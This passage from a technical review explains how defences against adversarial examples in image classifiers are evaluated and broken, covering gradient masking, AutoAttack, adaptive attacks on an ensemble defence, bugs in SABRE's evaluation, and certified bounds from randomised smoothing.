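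Guesmi and Shafique also plotted the loss around an image and found a smooth, nearly flat surface. The plot extends only 3/255 in total length along two random directions, about a five-hundredth of the distance the attacker can move the image. Zhang and colleagues made a more useful plot of the ensemble defence, with one axis pointing towards a known adversarial example. It showed tall spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the random choices fixed.

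None of this proves that DRIFT masks its gradients. Guesmi and Shafique's strongest tests on the transformer averaged exact gradients over the random filters, and accuracy was still 56.74% under PGD and 54.90% under AutoAttack. But the finite-difference check used BPDA with the identity in place of the filters, which was less effective, leaving accuracy at 64.17% under PGD. Their theorem limits how well an example made on one filter transfers to the others, but it doesn't cover an attack on all the filters together.

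They also argue that DRIFT avoids false robustness because every part of it is differentiable. But *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports remarkably strong gradient masking in models with a differentiable convolutional front end and a skip connection, the same general design as DRIFT's filters.

### AutoAttack

One way to guard against a single faulty gradient is to combine attacks with different weaknesses. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack has four parts:

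- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, which adjusts its own step size
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the nearest point on the class boundary
- Square Attack, which uses no gradient

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because attacks often succeed on different images. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy, together they may leave as little as 20%. Athalye and colleagues had already recommended this image-by-image scoring. Using different kinds of attack also matters. Mahmood and colleagues note that running several iterative white-box attacks is not a useful form of analysis, and PGD, MI-FGSM and APGD all failed on their ballot classifiers when using the cross-entropy loss.

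AutoAttack catches many common mistakes, including badly chosen step sizes, a saturated softmax and some gradients that are zero everywhere. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case. It can also work on random defences. *A Curious Case* reports that AutoAttack was effective on random ensembles of varied models that had fooled ordinary PGD. (The name is not always a guarantee of the full set: Yadav and colleagues used only the cross-entropy version of APGD.)

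AutoAttack runs the same procedure on every model, so it doesn't replace a purifier with the identity or remove a component to suit a particular defence. A 2019 guide by Carlini, Athalye and others recommended both gradient-free attacks, to check for masking, and attacks designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020), Tramèr and co-authors broke thirteen defences, though most of the developers had already attempted adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues add that developers who change a defence after testing it need a new adaptive attack that accounts for the change.

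### Ensemble everything everywhere

The ensemble defence shows how much an adaptive attack can add. It makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds noise to them and feeds them to one network. Small classifiers attached to different layers each produce a set of logits. A rule called CrossMax then adjusts the logits so that no single layer or class dominates, and uses the third-highest score for each class. Its developers claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, without adversarial training.

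Before building a new attack, Zhang and colleagues tested the original one using a method that Zimmermann and co-authors had proposed. They replaced the classifier's last layer and retrained it so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should find all these examples, but the original attack found only 60%. Because the evaluator knows that the examples exist, a miss shows that the attack is weak, not that the classifier is robust. Even an attack that finds them all may be too weak for the real defence.

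Zhang and colleagues suspected that CrossMax was hiding the model's gradients. CrossMax chooses the third-highest score, so small changes to most of the other scores have no effect until the order changes, which probably explains much of the problem. They built a copy of the model that averaged the layers' logits instead, attacked the copy, and ran the resulting images through the original. If CrossMax had made the model robust, these images should have failed to fool it. The table gives the original model's accuracy on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

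| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging, tuned steps and a logit loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a similar attack based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

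The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax, which an attacker can do only after reading how the defence works. All the techniques were already known. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main problem with current evaluations is how they are carried out, since breaking a defence now mostly requires using known attacks carefully.

A model can have gradients that people can interpret without being robust. The cat-like pictures had seemed to support the defence because many robust models have such gradients, but an earlier defence called ME-Net had them too and turned out to have little robustness.

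### Bugs in defences and attacks

A programming error can cause masking. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines SABRE, a defence accepted that year at a leading security conference. Carlini found clear signs of masking in the published evaluation and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. Changing one line reduced SABRE's robust accuracy to 0%.

SABRE's developers responded by adding a component that the original paper did not describe. This version had another bug, and changing one more line reduced its robust accuracy below the baseline's. They revised the defence again, and Carlini reduced its accuracy to 0% by disabling one line during the attack. He broke the next version by adding a minus sign to one of the attack's settings. Each revision blocked the previous attack without making the model robust.

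Attack code can also contain errors. In the first version of their study of the ensemble defence, Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks in sequence and measured each attack's changes from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image. After k stages, a pixel could have moved by k times the allowed 8/255. The ensemble's developer found the error, and for the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images and used a separate program to check them against the original images and the original defence. This precaution is easy to adopt, and it makes a reported success much more reliable than a reported failure, because anyone can check an adversarial image without trusting the code that produced it.

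Language models may eventually take over some of this work. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and co-authors, tests whether these models can break published defences without help. One agent broke 75% of defences written as simple exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. Language models have improved a lot since then, so current ones may do better.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on a failed attack

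A certified bound proves that no change within a given distance can alter the model's answer. Exact calculation provides such a bound for small networks. For larger ones, a common method is randomised smoothing, which adds normally distributed noise to many copies of the input, often a thousand, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies receive the winning class, the answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

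r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In practice the evaluator estimates p from samples and uses a cautious lower limit, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

The calculation uses only the model's answers, so a vanished gradient doesn't affect it. For the steep sigmoid at x = 0, with σ = 0.2, noise leaves the input below the boundary 93.3% of the time. Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.5, so r is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, exactly the distance to the boundary. The earlier guarantee, based on the function's largest slope, covered a distance of only 0.002. Both guarantees are correct, but a certified bound can be far below the true distance.

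Guesmi and Shafique quote certified accuracies for a smoothed ResNet-50 on ImageNet of 56% at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, 45% at 1 and 20% at 3. DRIFT kept 55.34% accuracy at a distance of 1 under their own attack. They acknowledge that the two kinds of figure don't give equivalent guarantees. At that distance, the smoothed network's robust accuracy is at least 45%, apart from sampling error, and DRIFT's is at most 55.34%, so either could be more robust. The guarantee also covers only small changes. On a 224-by-224 image, a distance of 1 lets an attacker change every value by about two-thirds of a colour level.

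Adversarial training usually provides no proof of robustness, but its results have held up much better than those of other defences. Athalye and colleagues could not break Mądry and colleagues' version, and they note that its original evaluation had tested for all five warning signs. On CIFAR-10, the network kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. AutoAttack later lowered this by 3 percentage points, to 44%, whereas the ensemble defence lost 51 points between AutoAttack and the adaptive attack. By 2024, the best adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench leaderboard had reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255.

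These figures are still upper bounds, and robustness to one kind of change may not extend to another. But where researchers have been able to calculate an adversarially trained network's robustness exactly, the attack's estimate was close to the exact value. PGD overestimated the robustness of Wong and colleagues' MNIST network by less than one percentage point.
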